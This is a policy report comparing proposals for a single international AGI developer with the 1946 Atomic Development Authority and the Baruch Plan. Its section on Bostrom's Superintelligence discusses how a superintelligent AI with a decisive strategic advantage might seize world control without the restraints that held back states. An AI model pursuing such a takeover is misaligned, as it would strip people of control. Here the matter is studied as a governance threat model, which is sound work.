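# Proposals for a single international AGI developer and the Atomic Development Authority of 1946

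## What a single international AGI developer would be

A single international AGI developer is an organisation through which states would build the most advanced artificial intelligence together, instead of leaving the work to competing companies and national programmes. Authors have proposed versions of it since 2017. Some want a shared laboratory alongside the existing ones, while others want a treaty that bans every rival project. The stricter version resembles the Atomic Development Authority, an international agency that a US report proposed in March 1946. The agency would have held the sole right to carry out dangerous atomic activities. Governments discussed it but never created it.

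### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One such system could both draft a contract and repair a bank's software, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Definitions vary. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures AI systems against a well-educated adult, scoring them from 0% to 100% on the kinds of tests psychologists give people. Companies use the term more loosely. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, conceded that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then welcomed reporters to the AGI era, according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

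The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public call for a prohibition, describes superintelligence as AI systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Chess programs already beat every human player, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have a comparable lead in other fields too, including scientific research and military planning.

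Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date, so the systems it covers keep changing. GPT-4 was one of them in 2023. By November 2026 the examples were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both new releases that the newsletter writer Zvi covered in *AI #195*. The meaning of this term is unsettled too. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists competing definitions based on relative capability, danger and training compute, along with the view that the whole notion is hype.

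Training compute is the total computation used to train a model, which involves repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its output. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP here means total operations, not operations per second. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and ten thousand such chips running perfectly would take a little over a day. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2×10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. He thinks another increase of that size is possible by 2030, in a data centre that would draw about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

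Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model without paying for the training. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight", while others guard them as their main asset. However, Belfield, writing in September 2024, judged that no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal staff from stealing the weights. The problem would be more serious for an international developer, since one successful theft could end its monopoly.

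A compute cap is a legal limit on the training compute that anyone outside an authorised body may use. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which it equated roughly with ChatGPT. By Belfield's figure, GPT-4 used twenty times that much. Legislators have so far used compute thresholds to impose duties on developers rather than to prohibit training. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) cites thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in the former US Executive Order 14110.

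Belfield grants that a rule about what a system can do, which is where the danger lies, would be more direct than a limit on the amount of computation used to train it. But developers know the size of a training run in advance, and they often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it. Computation is an imperfect proxy, however. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that models would keep improving under a fixed cap as developers found better data and algorithms. He envisages raising the limit in steps, each taken once some agreed condition is met. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime that would also restrict research likely to weaken the cap, and would track AI chips so that new ones go only to monitored data centres.

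### Three bodies that share a vocabulary

A cap alone only prohibits development above a limit, but if the states that impose it exempt one body of their own, that body is an exclusive developer. Two milder designs, the pooled laboratory and the inspectorate, are often given similar names.

| | Exclusive developer | Pooled laboratory | Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may build the most advanced AI? | The international body alone | The laboratory, and also companies and states | Companies and states, under common rules |
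| Who owns the chips and the weights? | The international body, for everything above the legal line | Member states jointly own the laboratory's; companies keep theirs | Companies and states; the inspectors only get access |
| What happens to a company that trains a large model on its own? | It breaks the law | Nothing: it is a lawful competitor | It may proceed if it reports the run and passes the checks |

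*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out the exclusive design most clearly. Under the consortium it proposes, private companies would still exist but would work on smaller or more specialised models.

The usual comparison for the pooled laboratory is CERN, the European particle physics centre, which many states fund and whose machines no single member could easily afford. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches a similar "AI Safety Project", which would have its own engineers and substantial computing power and would study the leading companies' models by agreement with them. The laboratory would therefore own chips, while the companies would own the most important model weights. Ho and colleagues expect this arrangement to cause trouble, because researchers with deep access to a model could copy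 it, and companies may refuse to let them in.

The inspectorate is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 and gained much of its authority from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Belfield describes what an AI equivalent would require of companies. Before a large training run, a company would notify its government and, in a later phase, submit a case that the run is acceptably safe. It would also report how it protects the model's weights. Auditors would compare the use of its data centres with what it had declared, and a regulator could hold back the finished model until satisfied by independent tests. A company that trained in secret would face a halt to the run and possible sanctions, and governments could stop it from accumulating advanced chips. The international agency would check that each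 state runs this system properly, and states without a certified system could not import the best chips. Large private training runs would remain legal, and the agency would build no AI.

This is a demanding form of inspection. Ho and colleagues describe a range of monitoring, from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspectors in large data centres. They expect consensus to get harder as the monitoring gets more intrusive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects further objections to an "IAEA for AI", including that AI may develop too fast for any agency to keep up, that private firms play a large role, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger.

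One design can also turn into another. Belfield separates his inspectorate from a development project led by the United States and its allies, but that project would start as a pilot and absorb the remaining projects in later phases. A pooled laboratory that has absorbed all its competitors is in practice an exclusive developer, even if no law forbids new ones. When a proposal's name doesn't make clear which design it means, the quickest way to tell is usually to check how it treats a company that trains models on its own.

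### The case for one developer

The argument for exclusivity starts from developers' fear of being overtaken. If one company shortens its safety tests to release a model sooner, its competitors must either do the same or lose ground, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes. Each company then spends less on safety than it would if it could take its time. A single lawful developer would have no competitor to fear, so it could wait until its tests were done.

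Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model the first half of this in "Racing to the precipice", and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. Each developer has a capability *c*, the speed it would reach without precautions. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Precautions slow it down, so its score in the race is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.

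Suppose two firms have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, and each regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. The weaker firm can reach a score of 0.7 by dropping all precautions. To stay ahead, the stronger firm has to keep its safety level just under 0.1, and the race ends with a probability of disaster of about 90%. If each firm valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the weaker firm would stop cutting precautions sooner and the stronger one could raise its safety level to 0.2, which is still a poor result. With no second firm, the first would have no score to beat, and full safety would only slow it down.

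There is a little evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants in a two-player game. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their risk of a setback at the end. They had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful and that personal attitudes to risk would matter, but the data supported neither prediction. In a later exploratory analysis, players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had just done so (the odds were roughly 1.8 times as high in the fullest statistical model). They also tended to choose it when they were behind, but this effect was weaker and reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest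 models. The experiment can't be used to estimate how much safety real laboratories give up, partly because the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster with advanced AI could hurt everyone.

Developers who faced a great danger might at some point stop racing even without a monopoly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. A low risk can keep them racing for ever, while a high risk rules out a perpetual race. But hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in the model, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and draws time and money away from safety research.

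Even if the mechanism is real, an inspectorate that held every company to the same precautions would also remove the advantage of cutting them. Supporters of an exclusive developer must therefore also claim that inspectors would miss violations or find them too late. The argument gives less support to a pooled laboratory, which would leave all the existing competitors in place and add another. An exclusive developer escapes competitive pressure only if its monopoly is real. If a powerful state stays outside the treaty or a member cheats, the developer has a rival, perhaps one whose progress it cannot see.

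One objection to a single developer is that it would concentrate power. Whoever controls the only lawful source of the most capable AI could decide which countries get to use it, and on what terms. In the worst case, they could turn it against everyone else, and no lawful competitor would have a comparable system to resist with. An international charter would not remove this risk, because the chips have to be on some state's territory, where a government could seize them, and a faction inside the organisation could take over.

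Supporters can answer that a race may also end with one winner, a company or a single government that answers to far fewer people. Belfield similarly argues that a joint project could be more legitimate, and less prone to misuse, than one led by big technology companies or a particular state. The strength of this answer depends on details such as the voting rules and the location of the machines, and on whether a race would end with one winner. If several developers would otherwise stay roughly level, the monopoly creates the concentration of power that its supporters hope to control.

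### Four relations to the 1946 plan

An AI proposal can relate to the Atomic Development Authority in one of four ways. It may cite the 1946 plan as its model and specify what it borrows.

Ho and colleagues cite the Atomic Development Authority, along with a nuclear fuel bank that the IAEA runs, as a possible inspiration for a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a public-private partnership that would spread access to advanced AI. They are interested in the Authority as a precedent for an international organisation that holds a powerful technology, but they do not propose to outlaw private development.

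A third group of proposals may share the design without naming it. A proposal shares the design if it would give one international body the sole right to do the dangerous work and have that body do the work itself. This resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because an author who starts from the race argument can arrive at a monopoly without having read about the 1946 proposal.

Finally, a proposal may share only a name with the 1946 plan. A proposal for inspections alone would not be a plan for a single developer, even if its author called it a new "Baruch Plan", after the version of the atomic proposal that the United States put to the United Nations in June 1946.

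## The Atomic Development Authority of 1946

In January 1946 the US State Department asked five consultants to work out how countries might control atomic energy together. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. J. Robert Oppenheimer had led the wartime laboratory that designed the bomb, and the other three were senior executives at a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric. After seven weeks the five proposed an Atomic Development Authority in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Most people know it as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* because it went to a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. The consultants called it "a place to begin", and the State Department published it for discussion, not as policy.

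The Acheson-Lilienthal report started from three premises in a declaration that the United States, Britain and Canada had issued in November 1945. These were that atomic weapons were destructive on a new scale, that no adequate military defence against them existed, and that no country could keep a permanent monopoly on them. The third was the most disputed. Some people argued that no other country could repeat what American industry had done, but scientists everywhere knew the basic physics, and every industrial country had a strong reason to try.

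An atomic bomb needs a material that can sustain a chain reaction, in which splitting nuclei cause others to split. The two available in 1946 were uranium 235 and plutonium. Huge plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium 235, a scarce form of uranium, from the common form. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium out of uranium. A reactor that makes plutonium also gives off heat, which engineers expected to turn into electricity. A country building nuclear power stations would therefore acquire much of what it needed for bombs.

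### Why inspection would not be enough

In 1946 most people who thought about how to control atomic weapons started with the idea of a treaty outlawing the bomb, with inspectors to check compliance. The consultants started there too but unanimously rejected it. Under such a treaty, a country could lawfully mine uranium, refine it and run reactors, and would commit a violation only when it put the product into a weapon. Because peaceful and military work were nearly identical through most of these stages, inspectors would have to find out what a government intended.

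Barnard and colleagues thought rivalry would make this hopeless. Each country would want ore and plants for its industry and as a reserve in case the treaty failed, and would see its neighbours lawfully collecting the same things. A government that suspected a neighbour of cheating would have a reason to start its own secret programme, and its precautions would look like cheating to the neighbour. Barnard and colleagues expected this competition to be far fiercer than the existing competition over oil.

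The practical difficulties were nearly as bad. The consultants cited an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion plant for separating uranium 235 would need 300 inspectors if a national government ran it. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists, probably including students, worked. They would see industrial secrets. Some officials would obstruct or bribe them, and others would be accused of it. The consultants guessed that Americans would resent all this as much as anyone. They also doubted that able scientists would take the job, and thought a purely policing agency would attract the sort of man who had joined the Prohibition squads.

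It would also fall behind. An inspector can't search intelligently for a type of factory he has never heard of, and a government with a new process would have every reason to hide it.

The consultants considered inspection a vital part of any system, but they wanted to reduce it to a task that people could perform. Their case against relying on inspection alone is mostly a judgement about how governments behave. They did not show how anyone had arrived at the figure of 300, and they admitted that secrecy had kept some of their evidence out of print. However, their central point does not depend on the figure. If the law permits nearly every step towards a weapon, even an inspector who sees every step may have nothing to report until very late.

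They then set six requirements for a better plan. It had to make enforcement manageable and give clear warnings early enough for other countries to act. If it collapsed, a country such as the United States could be no worse off than any other. It also had to encourage useful applications of atomic energy, adapt to new dangers and reduce rivalry over the dangerous work.

### What the Authority would do itself

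The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking dangerous atomic work away from nations and giving all of it to one international agency. It defined an activity as dangerous if the activity solved, or could solve with small alterations, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough uranium 235 or plutonium, and building the weapon. Mining the raw material therefore counted as dangerous, even though a mine alone cannot produce a bomb.

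| Activity | Who could do it | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority only | Forbidden to everyone else |
| Separating uranium 235 | The Authority only | Forbidden to everyone else |
| Making plutonium in reactors and extracting it | The Authority only | Forbidden to everyone else |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only | Forbidden to everyone else |
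| Generating power from denatured material | States and companies too | Licence, review of the design, frequent visits |
| Running small research reactors | States, universities and companies too | Licence, leased material, light inspection |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone | No limit on grounds of safety |

Denatured material is uranium 235 or plutonium mixed with a substance that makes it unsuitable for a bomb but still usable in a reactor. Barnard and colleagues believed that removing the substance would require a complex plant and considerable skill. They estimated that a state that diverted the contents of one licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

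The "safe" industry would depend on the dangerous one, because only the Authority's plants could make fuel for the licensed reactors. Those plants would also generate roughly one kilowatt of power for each kilowatt from the licensed reactors, so an international monopoly would produce about half of all atomic power.

The consultants wanted the other half, and nearly all research, to stay open to competition. They wanted the Authority to monopolise only what safety required, and warned that too much centralisation could make the sacrifices for security seem too great. How much they could leave to states depended on how well denaturing worked. Confidence in denaturing soon weakened, and three months later the American delegate told the United Nations that the public seemed to have overestimated it.

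### Owning and leasing the material

The Authority's first task would be to gain control of the world's uranium and thorium. It would own every useful deposit or hold it under an effective lease, run the mines and refineries, and own the stockpiles. It would sell by-products such as radium and vanadium through ordinary trade.

The Authority would still own the material after it left the Authority's plants. Barnard and colleagues gave the example of a research reactor. The people who wanted it would send their design to the Authority, whose engineers would check it and suggest improvements. The country's government, not the laboratory, would then hold a licence and a lease on the denatured fuel. From time to time the Authority would send scientists to work in the laboratory, where they would see what went on. The lease would give them the right to enter, so nobody would have to accuse the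 host of anything.

Power reactors needed more care. A licensed design was to have no space where an operator could insert fresh uranium to breed plutonium, and builders might have to make the iron or lead parts of the structure impossible to remove.

As an operator, the Authority could also make its own work easy to check, whereas an inspectorate would have to inspect each plant as its owner had built it. The Authority could leave a deposit in the ground if the output would be hard to audit, or choose one separation process over another because thefts would show up sooner.

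The plan was feasible only because uranium is unusual. It is the one natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and geologists believed that rich deposits occurred only under special conditions. It also had few other commercial uses in 1946, so control would disturb little existing trade. Thorium can't sustain a chain reaction without uranium, but a state with a fair amount of smuggled uranium could use thorium to make more explosive, so the consultants included thorium too. They conceded that the problem would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could be obtained from clay or iron, and they claimed only that their scheme would hold for the next decade or two. In December, the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) endorsed the same technical finding about uranium and thorium.

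The consultants left several hard questions to negotiators, including how the Authority would compensate the owners of deposits and which mines it should work when it didn't need them all.

### An unauthorised mine as a warning

With a monopoly in place, the law could forbid anyone else from carrying out the operation, whatever its purpose. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls the opening of a mine by anyone else a "red light" that needs no further evidence. The consultants reasoned that it is much easier to notice a forbidden activity than to notice that a lawful one is being carried out unlawfully.

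Suppose a country has signed an inspection treaty and runs a declared mine that yields 1,000 tonnes of uranium ore a month for power stations. It secretly diverts 30 tonnes a month to a bomb programme. Inspectors weigh the ore at the mine and measure the uranium that leaves the refinery. But ore varies in richness, and some uranium always stays behind in the waste, so the two figures never match exactly and a gap of 3% proves little. The country might instead open an undeclared mine in a remote valley. If an inspector finds it, the government can say that it was about to declare the mine and that the ore is for electricity. At worst it has broken a reporting rule. To prove anything more serious, the inspectors must trace the ore to a weapons plant, and until then they are accusing a government of bad faith on weak evidence.

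If the same country were under the Authority, the Authority would own the declared mine and run it with its own staff, so the government would have no accounts to falsify. It would have to steal ore from the operator or dig elsewhere. A new shaft in the valley would be a violation from the first day, whatever the ore was for. The Authority's geologists would have surveyed the country, so they would know which valleys could contain uranium and where to look for illegal mines.

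Barnard and colleagues suggested that if the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court. If the evidence satisfied the judges, they could ask the government to admit inspectors. The consultants offered this as an idea for further study and did not say what should happen if the government refused.

The country could still hide its mine, and the consultants conceded that camouflage or a remote location could make a particular operation much harder to detect. But to make a bomb, the country would also need a refinery, a reactor or separation plant, and a weapons works. Each would be illegal, and many would be hard to conceal, so the consultants concluded that no state could hide a programme large enough to threaten others. That conclusion depended on the technology of 1946, when the plants at Oak Ridge were enormous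 and used huge amounts of power, though the consultants noted that no law of nature required them to be so large.

Soviet-bloc delegates rejected the idea of starting with materials. According to the UN's *Security Council Official Records* (1948), the Ukrainian delegate, Manuilsky, argued that ore harms nobody until someone orders a bomb, and that the Americans wanted to control things instead of what people do. He compared their approach to Chicago banning the slaughter of cattle and the butchers replying that the city must first control the ore that goes into their knives. He wanted to ban the weapon first, then use control to enforce the ban. His comparison misses the consultants' difficulty. It is easy to see whether a butcher has killed a cow, but a ban on bombs does not help an inspector tell a peaceful uranium mine from a military one.

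### A line that could move

The division between safe and dangerous work would change over time. If someone found a way to make a bomb from denatured plutonium, a licensed power station would immediately become a weapons risk. If another element turned out to sustain a chain reaction, the Authority would have to control that element too. Barnard and colleagues therefore wanted the charter to define which work was clearly safe and which was clearly dangerous, and to include a procedure for reclassifying the rest.

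They did not settle who could move the line between the activities reserved to the Authority and those left to states. Some changes might need the consent of each state and others only that of a UN organ, while the Authority might make minor ones itself. They also did not explain how the Authority would take back an activity in which states had already invested. These were large gaps, because whoever moved the line would also decide how much of a growing industry belonged to the monopoly.

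To draw the line well, the Authority had to know at least as much as anyone who might try to evade it. The consultants thought it could learn enough only by doing the work itself. Its staff would prospect for ore, design reactors and look for cheaper ways to separate uranium, and some of them would also visit the licensed plants. They would probably be more useful there than ordinary inspectors because they could give the operators technical help. The consultants also expected a developing agency to recruit better people than a police force could, as the young airlines had done by offering staff a part in something new.

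Although the Authority's purpose was to prevent atomic war, the consultants wanted its research to include atomic explosives, for two reasons. First, nobody yet knew what kinds of weapon were possible, and the consultants thought it dangerous for the agency in charge of safeguards to remain ignorant. Second, a worldwide ban on such research would be hard to enforce, and leaving it to states would bring back the rivalry that the plan was meant to end. The Authority would therefore be the world's only lawful centre of expertise in atomic weapons.

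### Plants in many countries

Every mine and reactor would still be on some country's territory, and the consultants did not think the Authority could defend them against the host's army. They expected a United Nations guard to be little more than a token. They relied instead on a strategic balance, in which the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among nations so that if one government seized those within its borders, others would have similar ones within reach. The charter itself would probably have to include the plan for distributing them.

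At the time, the entire atomic industry was in the United States. Other countries could either trust American intentions or build secret programmes of their own, and the consultants thought those countries would feel safer only once the Authority ran comparable plants on their soil.

Dispersal alone would not stop a sudden attack. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also recommends keeping stockpiles as small as the economics allowed, keeping the material denatured or too dilute for bombs where possible, and designing plants to be hard to convert. Under those conditions, the consultants estimated, a state that seized a plant would need at least a year to produce enough weapons to significantly affect a war. The seizure would give other states a clear warning and a year to prepare, if necessary by taking over the plants in their own territory.

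When Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June, he put the time from seizure to a single bomb at 12 months, or perhaps much less if the state had prepared in secret (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He added that presumably no nation would start a war with only one bomb. His figure sounds similar to the consultants' but measures something else, and neither he nor the consultants showed how they had reached their estimates.

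Baruch's figures also show a drawback of the balance. He thought that another country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but could build one in a year once the Authority had put a plant on its territory. The scheme would thus have given several states a shorter route to the bomb in return for a clear warning if any of them took it.

The plants would also have produced valuable power, so countries would have competed to host them. The consultants decided that security would determine which country got a dangerous plant. The host could then choose the site within its borders and would distribute the electricity or steam. They suggested competitive bids for licensed power stations, where location mattered less. A country without much coal or water power would offer more than one with plenty.

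### Oversight and the handover

The consultants spent much less effort on who would govern the Authority. It would be a subsidiary agency of the United Nations with its own charter and an internationally recruited staff. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggests that some organ of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, should oversee it roughly as the Bureau of the Budget and congressional committees oversee American agencies, by reviewing their work and spending without running them from day to day. The consultants proposed no voting rule for the overseers and no penalties for a state that broke the treaty, leaving such matters to the negotiations.

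The Acheson-Lilienthal Report covers in more detail how the United States would give up its lead, which the report predicted would disappear within five to twenty years anyway. Control of raw materials had to come first because every other safeguard depended on it. The Authority would begin its survey and set up laboratories while Oak Ridge and Hanford remained in American hands. The production plants would follow, and then the work on explosives. Some American facilities would close, others would pass to the Authority, and others would get counterparts abroad.

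Knowledge would pass in stages as well. Acheson's committee, in the letter that it attached to the report of Barnard and colleagues, described four:

- During the talks at the United Nations, the United States would reveal what other governments needed to judge whether the plan could work.
- When the Authority came into being, it would receive most of the remaining science.
- Before it began industrial production, it would get the practical know-how.
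- Only at the last stage, when it took over research on explosives, would it learn how to build a bomb.

The committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme. It also stressed that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the start. If the arrangement broke down halfway, the plants still on American soil would leave the United States well placed.

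The consultants treated the timetable as a separate matter that would affect whether other countries accepted the plan, but not whether it would work once they had. The two questions were hard to separate, because the early stages required other states to open their territory to foreign geologists and give up their uranium while the United States kept its bombs and could go on making more. A government that distrusted the United States had little reason to agree to that, and without the Soviet Union the monopoly could not have covered the world.

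### Baruch's changes and the vote

President Truman had chosen Baruch, a financier, in March 1946 to represent the United States in the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch presented his version of the plan on 14 June. He kept the exclusive agency, the licences, the movable line, the Authority's own research and the dispersal of plants, but he was less strict about ownership. In *The Baruch Plan* he asked for "managerial control or ownership" of the dangerous activities, and he wanted the Authority to have "dominion" over uranium and thorium, in a form that could vary from one deposit to another.

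His main addition was punishment. The consultants had been content with a loud alarm that would give other states time to respond, alone or together. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix severe penalties in advance for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating material suitable for one illegally;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed;
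- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms.

He also raised the possibility of punishing individuals, on the principles of the Nuremberg trials, and insisted that no state could use a veto to protect a violator. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could impose penalties only if the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all agreed, so any of the five could have blocked its own punishment. The United States would stop making bombs only after the system of control, including its penalties, was working.

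Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reports that delegates applauded the speech but grumbled about the veto clause in private, where some called it "unrealistic". They had a point, because seriously punishing one of the five permanent members of the Security Council would probably have meant a major war, and changing the voting rule would not have made that punishment easier to carry out. The clause might have helped against a small state, since no great power could then have shielded an ally.

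The Soviet Union answered with its own proposal on 19 June, and the two sides hardly moved afterwards, according to Wu (1972) in *The Baruch Plan*. The Commission approved its first report, which included Baruch's ban on the veto, on 30 December 1946. Ten members voted for it and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a cable sent home that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, objected that the report did not place control under the Security Council, that its treatment of the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should come first. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. In May 1948 the Commission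 reported a stalemate. On 22 June the Security Council voted on an American resolution about the Commission's reports. Nine members supported it, but the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against, and the Soviet vote counted as a veto, according to the Department of State (1948). The Council then passed a Canadian text that only sent the reports on to the General Assembly, with nine votes in favour and two abstentions, according to the voting record of UN Security Council resolution 52 (1948). The Assembly pressed for more talks, which ended in November 1949, soon after the world had learned of the first Soviet atomic explosion.

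### The features of the design

The first twelve features below come from the consultants, and the last is Baruch's.

1. One international agency has the sole right to carry out the dangerous activities, everywhere in the world.
2. The agency does this work itself, with its own staff, mines and plants.
3. Control begins with a scarce raw material that every bomb requires.
4. The agency owns the dangerous material and only leases it out, in a form unsuited to weapons.
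5. An unauthorised operation is illegal whatever its purpose, so its mere existence is a warning.
6. States, companies and universities keep the safe activities, under licence where necessary.
7. The line between safe and dangerous can move as knowledge changes.
8. The agency does its own research, including research on weapons, to remain the best-informed body in the field.
9. Plants and stockpiles are spread among nations in a strategic balance.
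10. Small stocks and cautious designs leave a year or more between a seizure and a militarily important number of weapons.
11. An organ of the United Nations oversees the agency.
12. The leading state hands over its plants and knowledge in stages, starting with control of raw materials.
13. The treaty fixes penalties in advance, and no state can veto them.

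## 2014 to 2022: the atomic plan enters writing about AI

Writers on AI took up the 1946 plan and the idea of a shared AI laboratory separately. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the Baruch Plan in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* because he wanted to know what a country or a project would do with an overwhelming lead. In 2017, the psychologist Gary Marcus called for an AI laboratory like CERN because he thought AI research was stuck.

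### The Baruch Plan in *Superintelligence*

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a project with a "decisive strategic advantage". A participant in the online discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) describes this as a lead in technology and other respects large enough for complete world domination. A project that used such a lead to take control would form a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level in the world. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom warns that a singleton might be bad, but he also sees a case for creating one deliberately. If the world waits, a small group may seize power and keep the benefits, whereas a singleton formed beforehand could share them more fairly.

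Bostrom's historical example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had the atomic bomb. *Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review article by Ben Walker that follows the chapter closely, describes two ways the United States could have used its monopoly. It could have threatened the Soviet Union with a nuclear first strike and carried one out if necessary, a policy that the mathematician John von Neumann advocated and the philosopher Bertrand Russell sometimes supported. Or it could have bargained for a world government strong enough to stop anyone else from building the bomb. The article presents the Baruch Plan as a mild version of the second option, and says Stalin refused it because there would have been no veto, so the Western powers could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

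Bostrom then asks whether a superintelligent AI in the same position would hold back as the United States did. States rarely stake everything on an even chance of doubling what they have. Their leaders also have to worry about disloyal factions and the human and moral consequences of an attack. An AI might have none of these reasons for restraint. Bostrom uses the Baruch Plan here as evidence of how the holder of a monopoly behaves, not as a design for organising AI research. Walker imagines a "digital version of the Baruch plan" in which a dominant country persuades the others to give up their AI, but he mentions no international body that would build AI.

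*Superintelligence 28*, a set of notes for the same reading group, summarises chapter 14, in which Bostrom returns to cooperation. He expected collaboration to slow the race, leaving more time for safety. He also expected it to help projects share safety ideas and to spread the benefits more evenly. An international project might need almost complete isolation from the outside world to keep its work secure. Countries would find it easiest to agree before they knew who stood to gain most, but few would then think the project important. Bostrom suggested starting with a "common good principle", under which developers would build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The summary does not list a ban on rival projects or connect the international project with the Baruch Plan.

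Miles Brundage, whose reply appears in the same notes, pointed out that a secretive international effort makes sense only if the last steps to superintelligence are fairly easy, rather than "a long and incremental slog". He also thought the race model too simple, since customers might reward safer companies and some safety work might make the products better. Another reader, a software developer, doubted that a large international team could write good software. He suggested that one core team in one place write it while outside teams learned how it worked and searched for flaws.

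In the earlier discussion under KatjaGrace's post, a participant suggested an international agreement to temporarily limit the hardware available to AGI. The idea resembles the compute caps proposed in 2023, but it depended on theoretical results that nobody yet had.

### A CERN for teaching machines to read

In July 2017 the New York Times published Marcus's essay *Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here's How to Move It Forward*, which set out his case for an international laboratory. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted it. Marcus had worked in universities and had founded an AI company that Uber bought, and he thought neither university nor company laboratories would make the next breakthrough.

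Marcus's example was machine reading. A program that understood a text would have to parse the sentences, connect them with what it already knew and work out what the writer had left unsaid. He thought each of these problems could occupy a university laboratory for a lifetime. Companies such as Google and Facebook could afford to tackle them together, but quarterly reporting pushed them towards narrower work such as placing advertisements. CERN had thousands of scientists, billions of dollars and a few well-defined goals, and it shared its results with the world. OpenAI, then one of the largest "open" efforts in AI, had about 50 staff.

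Marcus proposed what this report calls a pooled laboratory. He wanted an international mission to teach machines to read, preferably one that made AI a public good and not "the property of a privileged few". That phrase is about who would own the results. He did not ask for a monopoly on the research, and he said there was nothing wrong with what the companies were doing.

Marcus did not base his argument on the danger of a race either. A month earlier, at the AI for Good Global Summit, he had said that strong AI was not nearly as close as many people believed, according to TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017). He wanted one large laboratory because he thought the existing ones were too small or too distracted, whereas the consultants of 1946 wanted one agency to do the dangerous work because competition over it could lead to war. His proposal would have sped AI up, and someone worried about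 safety could reasonably have opposed it. Later authors also used the CERN label for stricter designs.

### One AGI under a United Nations treaty

*Beyond MAD?*, published in February 2018 in a journal of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, is the earliest text here that comes close to proposing an exclusive developer. The "MAD" in the title is mutually assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) feared that states and companies would cut corners on safety to build AGI first. They thought mutually assured destruction would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe with AGI, since a state could use an AGI to wreck a rival's economy or power grid.

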